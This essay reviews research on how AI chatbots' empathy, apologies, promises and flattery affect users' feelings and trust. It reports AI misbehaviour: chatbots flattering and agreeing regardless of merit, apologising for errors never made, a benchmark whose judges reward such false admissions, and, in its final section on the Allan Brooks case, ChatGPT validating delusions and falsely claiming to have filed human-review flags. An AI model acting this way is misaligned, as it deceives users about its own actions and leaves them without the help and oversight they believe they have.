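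People rated the attuned counsellor as more empathetic than the neutral one, with average scores of 51.3 and 44.4 on a scale covering 12 traits such as warmth. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.281, and 0.14 already counts as large. Copying people's body language had no significant effect on perceived empathy. One participant called a neutral counsellor "much more interrogative and less supportively reactive".

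Besides kind phrases, the attuned wording included references to what participants had told the counsellor. The counsellor had to use this information correctly, and participants often mentioned that when they explained why they felt listened to. The counsellor sometimes mistook a thoughtful pause for the end of an answer and started talking. People complained about this even in the attuned conversations, and one participant doubted that the counsellor had fully registered the responses. Nobody asked the counsellor to do anything beyond talk, so the experiment couldn't show how people react when kind words accompany a refusal or a failure to act.

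Users also mean more by empathy than phrasing. The 21 chatbot users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* named five parts of it: understanding, resonating (feeling what the other person feels), caring, expressing and helping. Most thought a chatbot could not resonate or care, but they found that it could understand, express empathy and help, and they valued this. They judged its understanding by what it did, such as remembering earlier details or asking a perceptive question. Helping, to them, meant giving practical advice and, where necessary, disagreeing. The researchers recruited only people who had already felt empathy from a chatbot, so the interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

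### From feeling heard to being better off

The argument for validating words has three premises:

1. People in distress often want to be understood.
2. An assistant's wording can make them feel understood.
3. People who feel understood are better off for it.

If all three are true, an assistant can benefit people in distress through wording alone.

People often want to be understood, but many also want help. The interviewees who counted helping as part of empathy would presumably find a reply less empathetic if it offered only sympathy.

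There is good evidence that wording can make people feel understood, at least for a few minutes. The virtual counsellor's attuned wording raised its ratings, and the recipients in Yin and colleagues' experiment reported feeling heard themselves. Much of the other evidence comes from onlookers, such as the 500 people who scored the Reddit replies, and the person who wrote the post might have reacted differently. People's reactions also vary. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people found social gestures from AI unfulfilling or inappropriate in some studies, but responded to them in meaningful ways in others.

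The premise that people who feel understood are better off is the hardest to support, because these studies measured reactions during the session or soon after it. Sympathy could calm the user with the overdue rent enough to write to the landlord, or it could relieve just enough pressure that the user puts the letter off for another week. The user would give the conversation the same high rating in either case, so researchers would have to ask the next day whether the user had written the letter.

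Some of the benefit may also come from talking, whatever the assistant replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes. They benefited emotionally and psychologically regardless of whether they thought they were talking to a person or a computer. If putting a problem into words is what helps, a neutral assistant that lets people talk may do nearly as much good as a warm one. The benefit would then appear on both sides of the subtraction that defines D and cancel out. In the experiment with the broken game, however, telling the computer about their frustration did not make the venting group play longer, which is a reason to doubt this explanation. But that group filled in a short questionnaire about a game, which is very different from having a long conversation about one's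 feelings.

Feeling understood can also have drawbacks. Some interviewees told chatbots more sensitive things than they would otherwise have shared, because the chatbots seemed to understand them and were helpful. People also don't always choose what they rate highly. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants who could choose the source of empathy tended to pick a human. They may want something that a rating of the text doesn't capture, such as knowing that somebody spent time on them.

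Validating words are still worthwhile, even if the comfort they bring lasts only a few minutes. This is especially true for someone who is grieving or awake at three in the morning and has no practical problem that an assistant could solve.

### When users notice the template

Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to miss the pattern in AI empathy at first and notice it after several conversations. They did not test this, since each rater saw only four to eight replies, written by a mix of humans and models. A chatbot that remembers its user might vary its approach over time.

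Noticing the pattern should make the stock phrases less convincing. Suppose a friend says "that makes sense" 90% of the time when they have followed your story and 30% of the time when they haven't. If you initially thought the two equally likely, hearing the phrase should raise your estimate of the chance that they followed to 75% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). If a chatbot says it 95% of the time in both cases, your estimate should stay at 50%, because the phrase doesn't depend on whether the chatbot has understood.

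The six models that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied validated the person's feelings in 89–96% of replies. The posts they replied to all came from people seeking support, so the validation may usually have been apt, but a regular user would still learn to expect it. An accurate paraphrase is also part of the template, but it remains informative however often it appears, because a chatbot can't correctly restate that your sister has stopped answering your calls unless it has processed what you wrote. This could be why users keep mentioning specific details when they explain what made them feel heard.

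Words can also comfort people who don't take them as evidence of anything. Mourners know that "sorry for your loss" is a formula, but they still notice when someone fails to say it. Almost all of the 21 interviewees regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, yet they could find it meaningful. One said that you "fake yourself into believing" the chatbot has empathy because this is more comforting. The effect of AI labels suggests something similar, since people who know that a message comes from AI feel less heard but still feel somewhat heard. The comfort will probably shrink, but not disappear, as users get to know the template.

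A reply that misses the point may do more damage than a familiar phrase. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations between 109 office workers and language models for *SENSE-7*, and had the workers rate the empathy of each reply and of the whole conversation. Conversations with even one poor reply got substantially lower overall ratings. The workers particularly valued replies that grasped their perspective and fitted their situation, and they gave lower ratings when the model lost track of the conversation or didn't meet their expectations. This is a correlation, and some conversations may have gone badly for other reasons. But it suggests that an assistant that says it understands completely and then sends a long bulleted list can quickly lose the goodwill its first message earned.

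## Frustration when being heard has no effect

Frustration is the response to a blocked goal. *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (Martinez Montes and Khojah, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which something keeps a person from getting what they "have been led to expect". The user with the overdue rent is frustrated in the broader sense because they still have no usable advice on what to tell the landlord. Under the narrower definition, the assistant helped cause the frustration by saying "I'll keep it simple", which led the user to expect a short answer.

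Suppose a user thinks a complaint has a 30% chance of getting a shorter answer, and the assistant's warm promise raises this to 80%. If the next answer has another fourteen bullet points, it will disappoint the user more than it would have without the promise. But the promise may also have soothed the user for a moment, so whether it increases or reduces frustration overall depends on which effect is larger.

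### Having a say without getting a result

Psychologists who study fairness examined a similar trade-off long before chatbots. In an experiment Robert Folger published in 1977, people worked for several rounds and received an unfair share of the pay. Some had voice, meaning they could tell the person dividing the money what they thought of the split. The share gradually improved for some participants and stayed the same for others. People with voice reacted well when their share improved, but when it stayed unfair, having voice could leave people more dissatisfied than having none. Researchers call this the frustration effect.

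People often think a procedure is fairer when they can give their opinion, even if it changes nothing. In a 1990 study by E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a work goal. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter decided on the goal, some gave it afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who had no say did. So people seem to value being heard partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows that the person in charge respects them.

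Differences between the two experiments could explain their different results. Lind and colleagues' late speakers knew that the goal was final, so being asked for their views gave them no false hope. They also reacted to only one decision. Someone whose view is rejected once can suppose that the decision-maker considered it and had a good reason to decide otherwise, but this is harder to believe after several rounds with the same result.

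In 1979 Folger and three colleagues found that giving people a voice could make their reactions to unfair pay worse when they learned that a peer also considered the pay unfair. Someone who complains alone may doubt that the complaint is reasonable, and a peer's agreement removes that doubt. Users of AI assistants can easily find such agreement online. In 2025, anyone annoyed by ChatGPT's em dashes could see that many others had asked it to stop using them, without success.

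Whether the listener sincerely intends to consider what people say may matter most. In 2012 Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel published a survey of staff at a Dutch healthcare organisation on what they call pseudo voice, in which managers invite employees' opinions but don't intend to consider them. Employees who believed their manager was doing this spoke up less, and those who spoke up less tended to have more conflict in their teams. Because this was a survey, some of the conflict may have come first and made employees more suspicious of their managers.

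Users respond to what they perceive, and a promise that an assistant breaks every time will look much like an insincere one. This holds even though a language model can't be insincere in the way that a manager can, because it has no hidden plan to ignore the user. Assistants also typically respond to a complaint by suggesting that it has worked, which puts them in a worse position than Lind's experimenter, who admitted that the decision was final.

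### Buttons with little effect

Software has long had feedback controls that barely affect what it does. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet policy, published a study of whether YouTube's buttons for rejecting a recommended video stop similar videos from appearing. When someone clicks "Not interested", YouTube removes the video from view, which signals that it has registered the complaint.

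The study recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added its own button for rejecting videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, clicking it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, none. The researchers then looked for later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos. Compared with sending nothing, "Not interested" prevented 11% of these unwanted recommendations and "Dislike" prevented 12%. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

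YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That is a fair point about the buttons' purpose, but users can't see this policy when they click. In a survey accompanying the experiment, more than a third of those who had tried to control their recommendations said it had made no difference. The volunteers had chosen to install Mozilla's extension, so they were probably more dissatisfied than most users. Mozilla also did not compare different confirmation messages, so we don't know whether users would have felt better or worse if YouTube had openly ignored their clicks.

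### When a chatbot fails at a task

Researchers call it a conversational breakdown when a chatbot misunderstands a request or can't act on it. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, studied how the timing of a breakdown affects people. They had 257 participants each carry out three tasks with a prototype chatbot for banking and insurance, which failed on the first, second or third task, or on none of them. Half of the participants had tasks with serious consequences and half had tasks with minor ones. The researchers had chosen the tasks from a pool of 60 with the help of 63 other people.

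When the chatbot failed at a task, people trusted it less and felt worse, but both trust and mood recovered when it succeeded at the next one. Overall trust was lower the more recently the chatbot had failed, perhaps partly because people who saw it fail last had no later success to reassure them. The seriousness of the task made no difference after the interaction, which surprised the researchers. But the participants were given scenarios to work through, and a failed insurance claim would presumably matter more to someone who needed the money.

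The recovery is encouraging for developers, because one useful answer seems to repair much of the damage from a single failure. It may not apply to an assistant that fails in the same way every time, since its users never get the useful answer. Følstad and colleagues also did not vary how warmly the chatbot handled its failure, so their results don't show whether D is positive or negative.

People who use language models at work describe repeated frustration. Martinez Montes and Khojah surveyed 62 software engineers in industry and universities, almost all of whom knew the technology well. Frustration, or emotions such as annoyance that can develop into it, accounted for 54.6% of the feelings they described when a model didn't meet their expectations. The main trigger was a wrong or unhelpful answer, followed by misunderstood intentions and ignored preferences. Code that doesn't follow a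 team's formatting standards can be unusable until somebody rewrites much of it.

Another 27.8% of the feelings were related to sadness, including disappointment and guilt. Angry engineers mostly blamed the model, while those who felt disappointed or guilty often blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt. An apology from the assistant might help those who blamed themselves by shifting the blame away from them, though the survey didn't cover this.

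Most engineers lost motivation only briefly, if at all, and typically carried on with the task. One wrote that they were indifferent to wrong answers "unless it happens often". These were experienced users who knew the tools' limits and could do the work without them. Someone who turns to an assistant because they can't cope with a problem alone has fewer ways to carry on, so the engineers' resilience is weak evidence of how people in distress would react.

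### Angry customers and humanlike chatbots

In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence that raised expectations can make a disappointing result worse. They studied humanlike design, such as a name and a face, rather than sympathetic wording. They first examined a telecoms company's records of 461,689 chatbot sessions, about 7.5% of which had a satisfaction rating. Among customers who used angry language, but not among others, those who addressed the chatbot by its name gave lower ratings.

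Four experiments then tested whether the humanlike design was the cause. In one, participants imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip was broken and that the replacement would arrive too late. To make some participants angry, the researchers had them also imagine a delayed delivery and a customer service line that had passed them from one person to another. Everyone went through the same scripted chat, either with "the Automated Customer Service Center" or with "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had an avatar and called itself "I". The chat ended with a promise that a representative would get in touch.

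Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the plain system 2.58. Participants in the neutral scenario gave Jamie 3.44 and the plain system 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with sadness instead of anger, the effect reversed, and participants gave Jamie 2.53 and the plain system 1.90. Humanlike features can therefore please one unhappy person and annoy another, even if both get the same unsatisfactory outcome. Researchers who treat all distress alike could miss both effects.

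Another experiment measured what people expected of the chatbot before the chat and how they judged it afterwards. On a seven-point scale of how much it would do for them, they expected 5.50 from Jamie and 4.94 from the plain system. Afterwards they rated the two about equally, at 3.88 and 4.09. Jamie therefore fell short of expectations by an average of 1.62 points and the plain system by 0.85, although both had done the same thing. Angry participants were also less willing to buy from Jamie's company. The explanation that higher expectations led to lower willingness to buy had only modest statistical support, and the test of whether this effect differed between angry and neutral participants was not significant.

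One experiment by Crolic and colleagues resembles the table of four possible assistants because it varied whether the chatbot solved the problem as well as the type of chatbot. All the participants were angry. Some got a clear answer about the camera's features and a delivery date in time for their trip. The others got vague information and the promise of a call from a representative. Those who got the vague response rated the company 4.28 out of 7 after talking to Jamie and 5.06 after talking to the plain system. When the chatbot solved the problem, its type made no significant difference to the rating.

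This would be a negative D of about 0.8 points if a human name and face had the same effect as warm words. But the two are different, and the evidence that the effect depended on the outcome was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). A third version of the chatbot kept Jamie's name and use of "I" but had no avatar. Its company scored 4.69 after the vague outcome, which was not reliably different from the score for either of the other versions. The words alone may have caused some of the harm, but the experiment can't confirm it.

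The last experiment tested a remedy by telling some participants before the chat that the chatbot would do its best but that they shouldn't get their hopes too high. With this warning, they expected no more from Jamie than from the plain system, and the extra disappointment disappeared. When an assistant acknowledges a request, it could similarly warn that it may slip back into lists. This would resemble the study by Lind and colleagues, in which the late speakers knew that what they said couldn't change the goal.

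### Separating kind words from useful answers

An experiment with language models comes closer to measuring D. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and, separately, of competence. Each of 58 participants, mostly students, had two exchanges with the chatbot under each of the nine combinations. They talked about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after each pair of exchanges.

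The table gives the average change in these ratings as one quality increased from its minimal level. Each figure averages over the three levels of the other quality.

| Change in the chatbot | Frustration | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to medium | −1.95 | +1.97 | +2.56 |
| Competence, minimal to maximal | −2.16 | +2.31 | +3.02 |
| Warmth, minimal to medium | −0.67 | +0.54 | +0.67 |
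| Warmth, minimal to maximal | −0.74 | +0.60 | +0.53 |

Raising competence from minimal to maximal reduced frustration about three times as much as the same increase in warmth. Nearly all of the benefit of warmth came from the step from minimal to medium, and the further step to maximal reduced frustration by only 0.07 points. If minimal warmth came across as cold, people may have been reacting well to ordinary politeness. More effusive apologies from an already polite assistant might therefore barely reduce frustration.

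D is the effect of warmth when the chatbot is unhelpful, but the averages in the table also include helpful chatbots. Kadambi and colleagues say in their discussion that high friendliness without competence increased frustration. This can be true even though warmth reduced frustration on average, if it reduced frustration with competent chatbots enough to outweigh the increase with incompetent ones. They found no sign that warmth's effect on trust depended on competence (p = 0.90). D is therefore probably slightly positive for trust in this experiment, but its sign for frustration is unclear.

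A chatbot that answers poorly is also different from one that doesn't act on what users tell it. A poor answer about the Civil War doesn't involve ignoring a correction or breaking a promise. Participants had only two exchanges with each version, and their frustration was probably mild compared with that of someone who has asked for the same thing five times.

*Managing Anger*, by Li and Shih, deals with stronger feelings. They asked 1,208 American employees to recall something that had made them angry at work and discuss it with GPT-4o. In every condition the model used reappraisal, which means helping people see an event differently, for example by suggesting that a rude colleague might have problems at home. In some conditions it was also told to validate the person's feelings and say that it shared them. The experiment therefore compares warmer with more neutral wording when the problem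 at work remains unsolved.

Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, anger fell by 1.18 points on a seven-point scale with the added validation and by 0.92 without it. The difference of 0.26 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.49) is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants also thought the validating conversation had helped them more, rating its success at 3.82 out of 7 compared with 3.45. But validation produced no reliable additional reduction in negative emotions overall. The small benefit was for anger at somebody else, measured immediately after the conversation. Both versions also offered help with reappraisal, and neither ignored anything the person had asked for.

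Results are less favourable when the service has failed. Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang ran three experiments, at least one with a live language model, on customer service chatbots that acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions. According to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026), the empathy often made customers feel that the chatbot was intruding or threatening their control. They thought it less competent and were less satisfied with the service. A second summary from the university, *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026), adds that empathy from a human agent still helped. D appears negative here, at least for satisfaction.

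In an earlier paper, *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) suggested that the effect of a chatbot's sympathy depends on what the sympathy is about. They expected sympathy about a bad experience with a product to make the chatbot seem warmer and improve people's view of the service, but sympathy about the chatbot's own failure to draw attention to its incompetence and make things worse. They described their laboratory evidence as suggestive.

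Other research broadly fits this distinction. *Emotional Support from a Digital Assistant in Technology-Mediated Services* (Gelbrich, Hagel and Orsingher, 2021) reports four experiments in which reassuring words made people more satisfied with services such as a fitness app and more persistent in using a language-learning app. When there was a failure, it was the users who had fallen short of a goal, so they had no complaint against the assistant. In Klein and colleagues' experiment, the players whose computer apologised for freezing played for longer, but only after the freezes had stopped.

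A user who is upset about overdue rent may well feel a little better if the assistant sympathises, since the assistant didn't cause the problem. Sympathy is riskier when the user is complaining about the assistant's bullet points and the assistant then keeps using them. Kadambi and colleagues' results fit this distinction less neatly, because warmth reduced frustration on average even though the chatbot's own poor answers were a main cause of it.

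Some studies found no effect of emotional wording. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), 14 people used an emotionally sensitive chatbot and 16 used an insensitive one. Negative emotions fell in both groups, and two-thirds of participants said the chatbot had solved their problem. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure, but with only 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Shih found. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), human operators posed as an automated customer service system. The results suggest that apologies and empathy may have little emotional impact when customers think they are dealing with a machine. Misunderstandings and uncooperative replies had a clearly different emotional profile from supportive replies.

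The effect of wording may also change as failures accumulate. *Seeking empathy or suggesting a solution?* (Haupt, Rozumowski and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments comparing two messages that a chatbot could send after it failed to answer. One asked for the user's understanding and made the chatbot seem warmer; the other suggested a way forward and made it seem more competent. People's preference depended on whom they blamed for the failure and how often the chatbot had failed. A developer who tests an apology only on a user's first complaint could therefore choose the wrong response for later ones.

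### Failures that hurt some users more

The same failure can affect people differently. In a 2023 study, Kimi Wenzel and three colleagues randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many or few errors. Compared with Black participants who experienced few errors, those who experienced many were more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem, were in a less positive mood and thought less of the technology. White participants did not show this pattern.

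Wenzel and colleagues asked whether these errors might affect people the way misunderstandings between people of different races do. A white user may blame an error on bad software, while a Black user who has often had to repeat or change their way of speaking may take it as one more sign that the product was made for somebody else. Because the researchers controlled the error rates, the difference between the groups can't come from the assistant understanding white participants better.

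Outside the laboratory, Black users have also faced more errors. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognition systems, which got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Current systems are probably more accurate, but any remaining gap would add to the burden, because Black users would encounter more errors and be hurt more by each one.

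Wenzel and colleagues did not vary the assistant's wording, so we don't know whether an apology would have protected anyone's self-esteem. An apology might help if it made clear that the software was at fault. But hearing "Sorry, I didn't catch that" after every sentence could keep reminding people that the assistant can't understand how they speak. The experiment had 108 people in four groups, too few to estimate the size of these effects precisely. It does show that results averaged over all users could indicate mild frustration even when some of them come away thinking less of themselves.

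## Trust after apologies and false promises

Annoyance with an assistant may pass within minutes, but a loss of trust affects how the user treats it later. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on someone or something, and trustworthiness is how far it deserves that reliance. Either can change without the other. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, describe trust as calibrated when it matches a system's abilities and reliability. If an apology makes users trust an assistant more when it has not improved, their trust becomes less calibrated, unless they trusted it too little to begin with.

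Trust in an assistant's competence also differs from trust in its honesty. If the assistant tells the user with the overdue rent the wrong notice period, it damages trust in its competence, whereas falsely claiming to have read the lease damages trust in its honesty. Whether software can lie is debatable, but a user who can't rely on an assistant's reports about its own actions has much the same problem as someone with a dishonest adviser.

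### Whether an apology is a reason to trust

When a friend apologises for arriving late, you may expect them to be on time next week. One argument against trusting apologetic chatbots is that their apologies support no such expectation:

1. An apology gives you a reason to rely on an assistant more only if it predicts that the assistant will behave differently.
2. A chatbot's apology does not predict this.
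3. So a chatbot's apology gives you no reason to rely on it more.

The first premise is roughly right for trust in an assistant's competence but less convincing for trust in its honesty. "I'm sorry, I never opened the lease" is a truthful report of a fault, which is a reason to believe the assistant's later reports. But this holds only if the assistant doesn't also confess to faults it hasn't committed, and current chatbots often do. The philosophy paper *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) points out that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user expresses a grievance, whether or not it has any basis.

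Magnus and colleagues go further than the second premise and argue that chatbots can't apologise at all. They begin with the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest apologies, such as accepting responsibility, feeling regret and committing to reform. The recorded message that apologises for the wait on a bank's phone line has almost none of these. But Smith treats the list as an ideal, so an apology can lack some features and still be genuine. Magnus and colleagues therefore need further arguments.

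One objection to a model's apologies concerns language. An apology is an act performed with words, like an umpire's call that a player is out, and it requires the thought that *I* wronged you. A model produces the word "I" because people use it so often in its training text. Some philosophers think language models may have something like beliefs, but Magnus and colleagues reply that beliefs about the world wouldn't supply this first-person attitude.

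They also argue on moral grounds that accepting an apology treats the other party as able to commit to better conduct, which a chatbot that keeps nothing after the user closes the window can't do. Some products do carry information into later conversations. Magnus and colleagues answer that even if a chatbot performed better after apologising, this wouldn't show that the apology had expressed a decision to improve.

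That may be correct about the moral meaning of an apology, but a user deciding whether to rely on an assistant needs much less. Drivers can rely on a car's oil light, which feels no regret and makes no commitments, because it comes on when the oil is low. "I'm sorry, I've saved your preference for short answers" would be similarly useful if the software always saved a note when it produced that sentence, and if the note usually made later answers shorter. Magnus and colleagues allow for something like this when they suggest that better chatbots might credibly signal that they will avoid an error, express more remorse for graver mistakes, and not apologise for answers that were right.

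For now, apologies are only weakly linked to change. In the tests by Alnasser and colleagues described earlier, models gave up their claim only somewhat more often when they apologised than when they didn't, and the change was often for the worse because many of the abandoned claims were true. The tests did not examine whether an apology predicts anything about replies several turns later, when even a real change can fade. The second premise is therefore slightly too strong for the reply containing the apology and unproven for the rest of the conversation.

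Magnus and colleagues use a comparison to answer a possible objection, that users know all this and merely play along. When a chatbot states the capital of Peru, treating the sentence as testimony helps because it directs the user to a claim about the world that they can check. Treating "I'm so sorry" as sincere directs the user only to an imaginary speaker's feelings.

Unlike a chatbot, the company behind it can take responsibility and change the product. Some participants in *Who's Sorry Now* seemed to see this. When they explained how responsible they held chatbots for their actions, about 31% pointed to the people who build or use them.

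### Repairing trust after one failure and after several

Research on people supports the distinction between competence and honesty. In a 2004 study by Peter Kim and three colleagues, participants judged a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client, either deliberately or because the applicant didn't know the tax rules well enough. Apologising repaired trust better than denial when the accusation concerned competence, but less well when it concerned integrity.

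A common explanation is that even skilled people make mistakes, whereas one deliberate deception seems to reveal a person's character. An apology confirms the deception, while a denial leaves room for doubt. The response that best restores trust may therefore be the less honest one, and a developer who chose replies by their effect on trust could end up with a less trustworthy product. Kim and colleagues also found that apologies worked better when later evidence suggested guilt, and denials when it suggested innocence. Because assistants keep logs and users can often check their claims, a false denial would be risky even for a developer who cared only about trust.

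Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006) measured trust over repeated rounds of a game. Participants chose whether to pass money to a partner. The money grew when passed, and the partner could return a share or keep it all. The partner was selfish at first and later behaved well. Trust could recover after a consistent run of good behaviour, and a promise to change made it recover faster. But if the partner had also deceived participants, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of good behaviour. The deception also made the promise less effective.

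The partner in that game did start returning money, so the experiment shows how a promise works when good behaviour follows. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) studied what happens when the failures continue. People worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Denials did worst, and the other three had similar effects.

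The promises did no worse than the apologies, even though a robot that promises to improve and fails again has broken its word as well as made a mistake. Perhaps people regarded the promise as a standard phrase, or blamed the later failures on poor ability. They may be as lenient with an assistant that keeps promising short answers without giving them. A false claim to have already done something is harder to excuse in this way, and is more like the deception in Schweitzer and colleagues' game.

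### Which apologies people prefer

*Who's Sorry Now* examines the wording of chatbot apologies in more detail. Its 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. In one, the chatbot gives the wrong time for a booking. In another, it cites an article about mindfulness that doesn't exist. In the third, it suggests that Alice, who likes problem-solving and teamwork, become a nurse or a teacher, and she asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy.

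After Alice objected, participants saw two of three apologies and chose one. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a cause, such as a time zone mix-up, and the empathic one described how the error might have affected Alice. After each apology, the chatbot gave the same successful correction, and Alice thanked it.

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall and rote ones least, but this depended on the mistake. For the wrong booking time, they clearly preferred explanatory apologies to both empathic and rote ones. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, and some saw the explanation that the bias came from stereotypes in the training data as an excuse. For the invented article, no preference was statistically reliable.

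About half of the participants who picked an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation, while 61% of those who picked a rote one liked that it was short. Participants who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots tended to choose empathic apologies, and those who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour tended to choose explanatory ones. A few people who rejected the empathic apologies called them patronising or grovelling.

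An explanation could improve users' judgement as well as please them. The explanatory apology for the invented article said that the chatbot produced answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, which gives users a good reason to look up the next citation too. But a real chatbot may invent its explanation. Magnus and colleagues quote Google's Gemini, which wrote a story with a male surgeon and, when asked why the surgeon was a man, attributed the choice to "a subconscious bias on my part". An explanation like that sounds frank but gives the user little idea of when to expect the same mistake.

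Participants also said how they would react to each mistake. They were about equally angry and equally likely to stop using the chatbot in all three cases, but they were more willing to trust its next answer after the wrong booking time than after the biased advice or the invented article. This may be because the invented article looked dishonest and the booking time only careless, but the scenarios also differed in other ways. A time zone error has an obvious cause and is easy to check for, so people may have thought it less likely to recur.

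Every apology came with a correction, so these results don't show what happens when a chatbot apologizes and then repeats the error. A chatbot that insisted on its mistake appeared only in a question used to check participants' attention. Participants also judged Alice's problem rather than their own, and the apology they preferred may not restore trust. *Who's Sorry Now* cites earlier research in which people found apologetic robots more likeable, but found robots more capable if they also offered a plan for fixing the error.

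Tests that score only the wording can reward a needless apology. In *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, Hill, Owen and Hough (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 instructions for recovering from errors. AI judges rated its replies at 76.7% of the maximum score, compared with 48.9% without the instructions. The simulated user always objected with "I don't think that is right. Please try again", whether or not the first answer contained a mistake. Since the judges gave marks for identifying the error, a model could gain marks by admitting to a mistake it hadn't made.

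### Compliments and agreement

Flattery might increase trust, at least among people who don't notice it. Sun and Wang tested this with 224 American adults, who each discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for about six minutes. For half of the participants, the chatbot adopted their opinion after hearing it, and for the other half it kept presenting both sides. Separately, the chatbot gave half of the participants praise such as "That's an excellent point!" and kept a neutral, professional tone with the rest.

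Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed. They answered questions about whether it felt artificial or insincere, or was pretending in order to please them. The table gives the average scores out of 7.

| | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with participants made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic but made the neutral one seem more authentic. One participant compared the complimentary, agreeable version to a "yes man". The difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.033) but small, and each score has a standard error of about 0.2, so the differences between individual versions are uncertain. Participants also perceived little difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81 for qualities such as warmth.

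The evidence about trust is less direct. Sun and Wang infer from a statistical model that flattery combined with agreement lowered trust because it made the chatbot seem less authentic. But compliments also gave participants a stronger sense of human contact, which was associated with higher trust. So people can find a flattering assistant somewhat fake and still be drawn to rely on it.

The right-hand column of the table gives a rough estimate of D, the effect of warm wording when the assistant doesn't change. The complimentary chatbot scored 0.32 points higher than the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is no sign that warm words made a chatbot seem less sincere when it kept its position. Several participants said they liked it when the chatbot recognised their view and then offered another. However, participants had only given an opinion about cars.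 They had not corrected a mistake or asked the chatbot for anything, so its refusal to change was legitimate and did them no harm.

The neutral chatbot that agreed with everyone is more worrying. One participant who used it didn't think it agreed because of its programming, saying, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". Its instructions were to agree with whatever people said. It seemed about as authentic as the complimentary chatbot that kept presenting both sides, although its agreement didn't show whether the user was right. Developers who responded to complaints about flattery by removing only the compliments might make empty agreement harder to detect.

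### The Allan Brooks case

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in 2025. Over roughly three weeks, it convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. Brooks repeatedly asked whether this was real, and Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. Google's Gemini eventually helped him see that the discovery and the danger weren't real.

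Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, later studied Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, which runs to more than a million words. He published his analysis, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, in October 2025. *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), a blog post, reprints long extracts from the analysis and includes what happened after Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him.

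Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about this immediately to protect other users. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" for the company to review. According to Futurism, Brooks wrote, "Prove to me you're self reporting". ChatGPT told him that his distressed language had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When Brooks asked for the status of the report a few hours later, ChatGPT said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

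ChatGPT had no way to request a human review and had made up the details it gave about one. They were so convincing that Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, began to wonder whether the company had added the ability since Adler left. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. An ordinary user could hardly have known this if Adler had to ask.

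Each time Brooks asked ChatGPT about the report it claimed to have filed, it added more detail instead of correcting the claim. That fits the way a language model continues a conversation in which it has already made such a claim. Asking an assistant whether it really did something is therefore a poor check, because the answer comes from the same source as the original claim.

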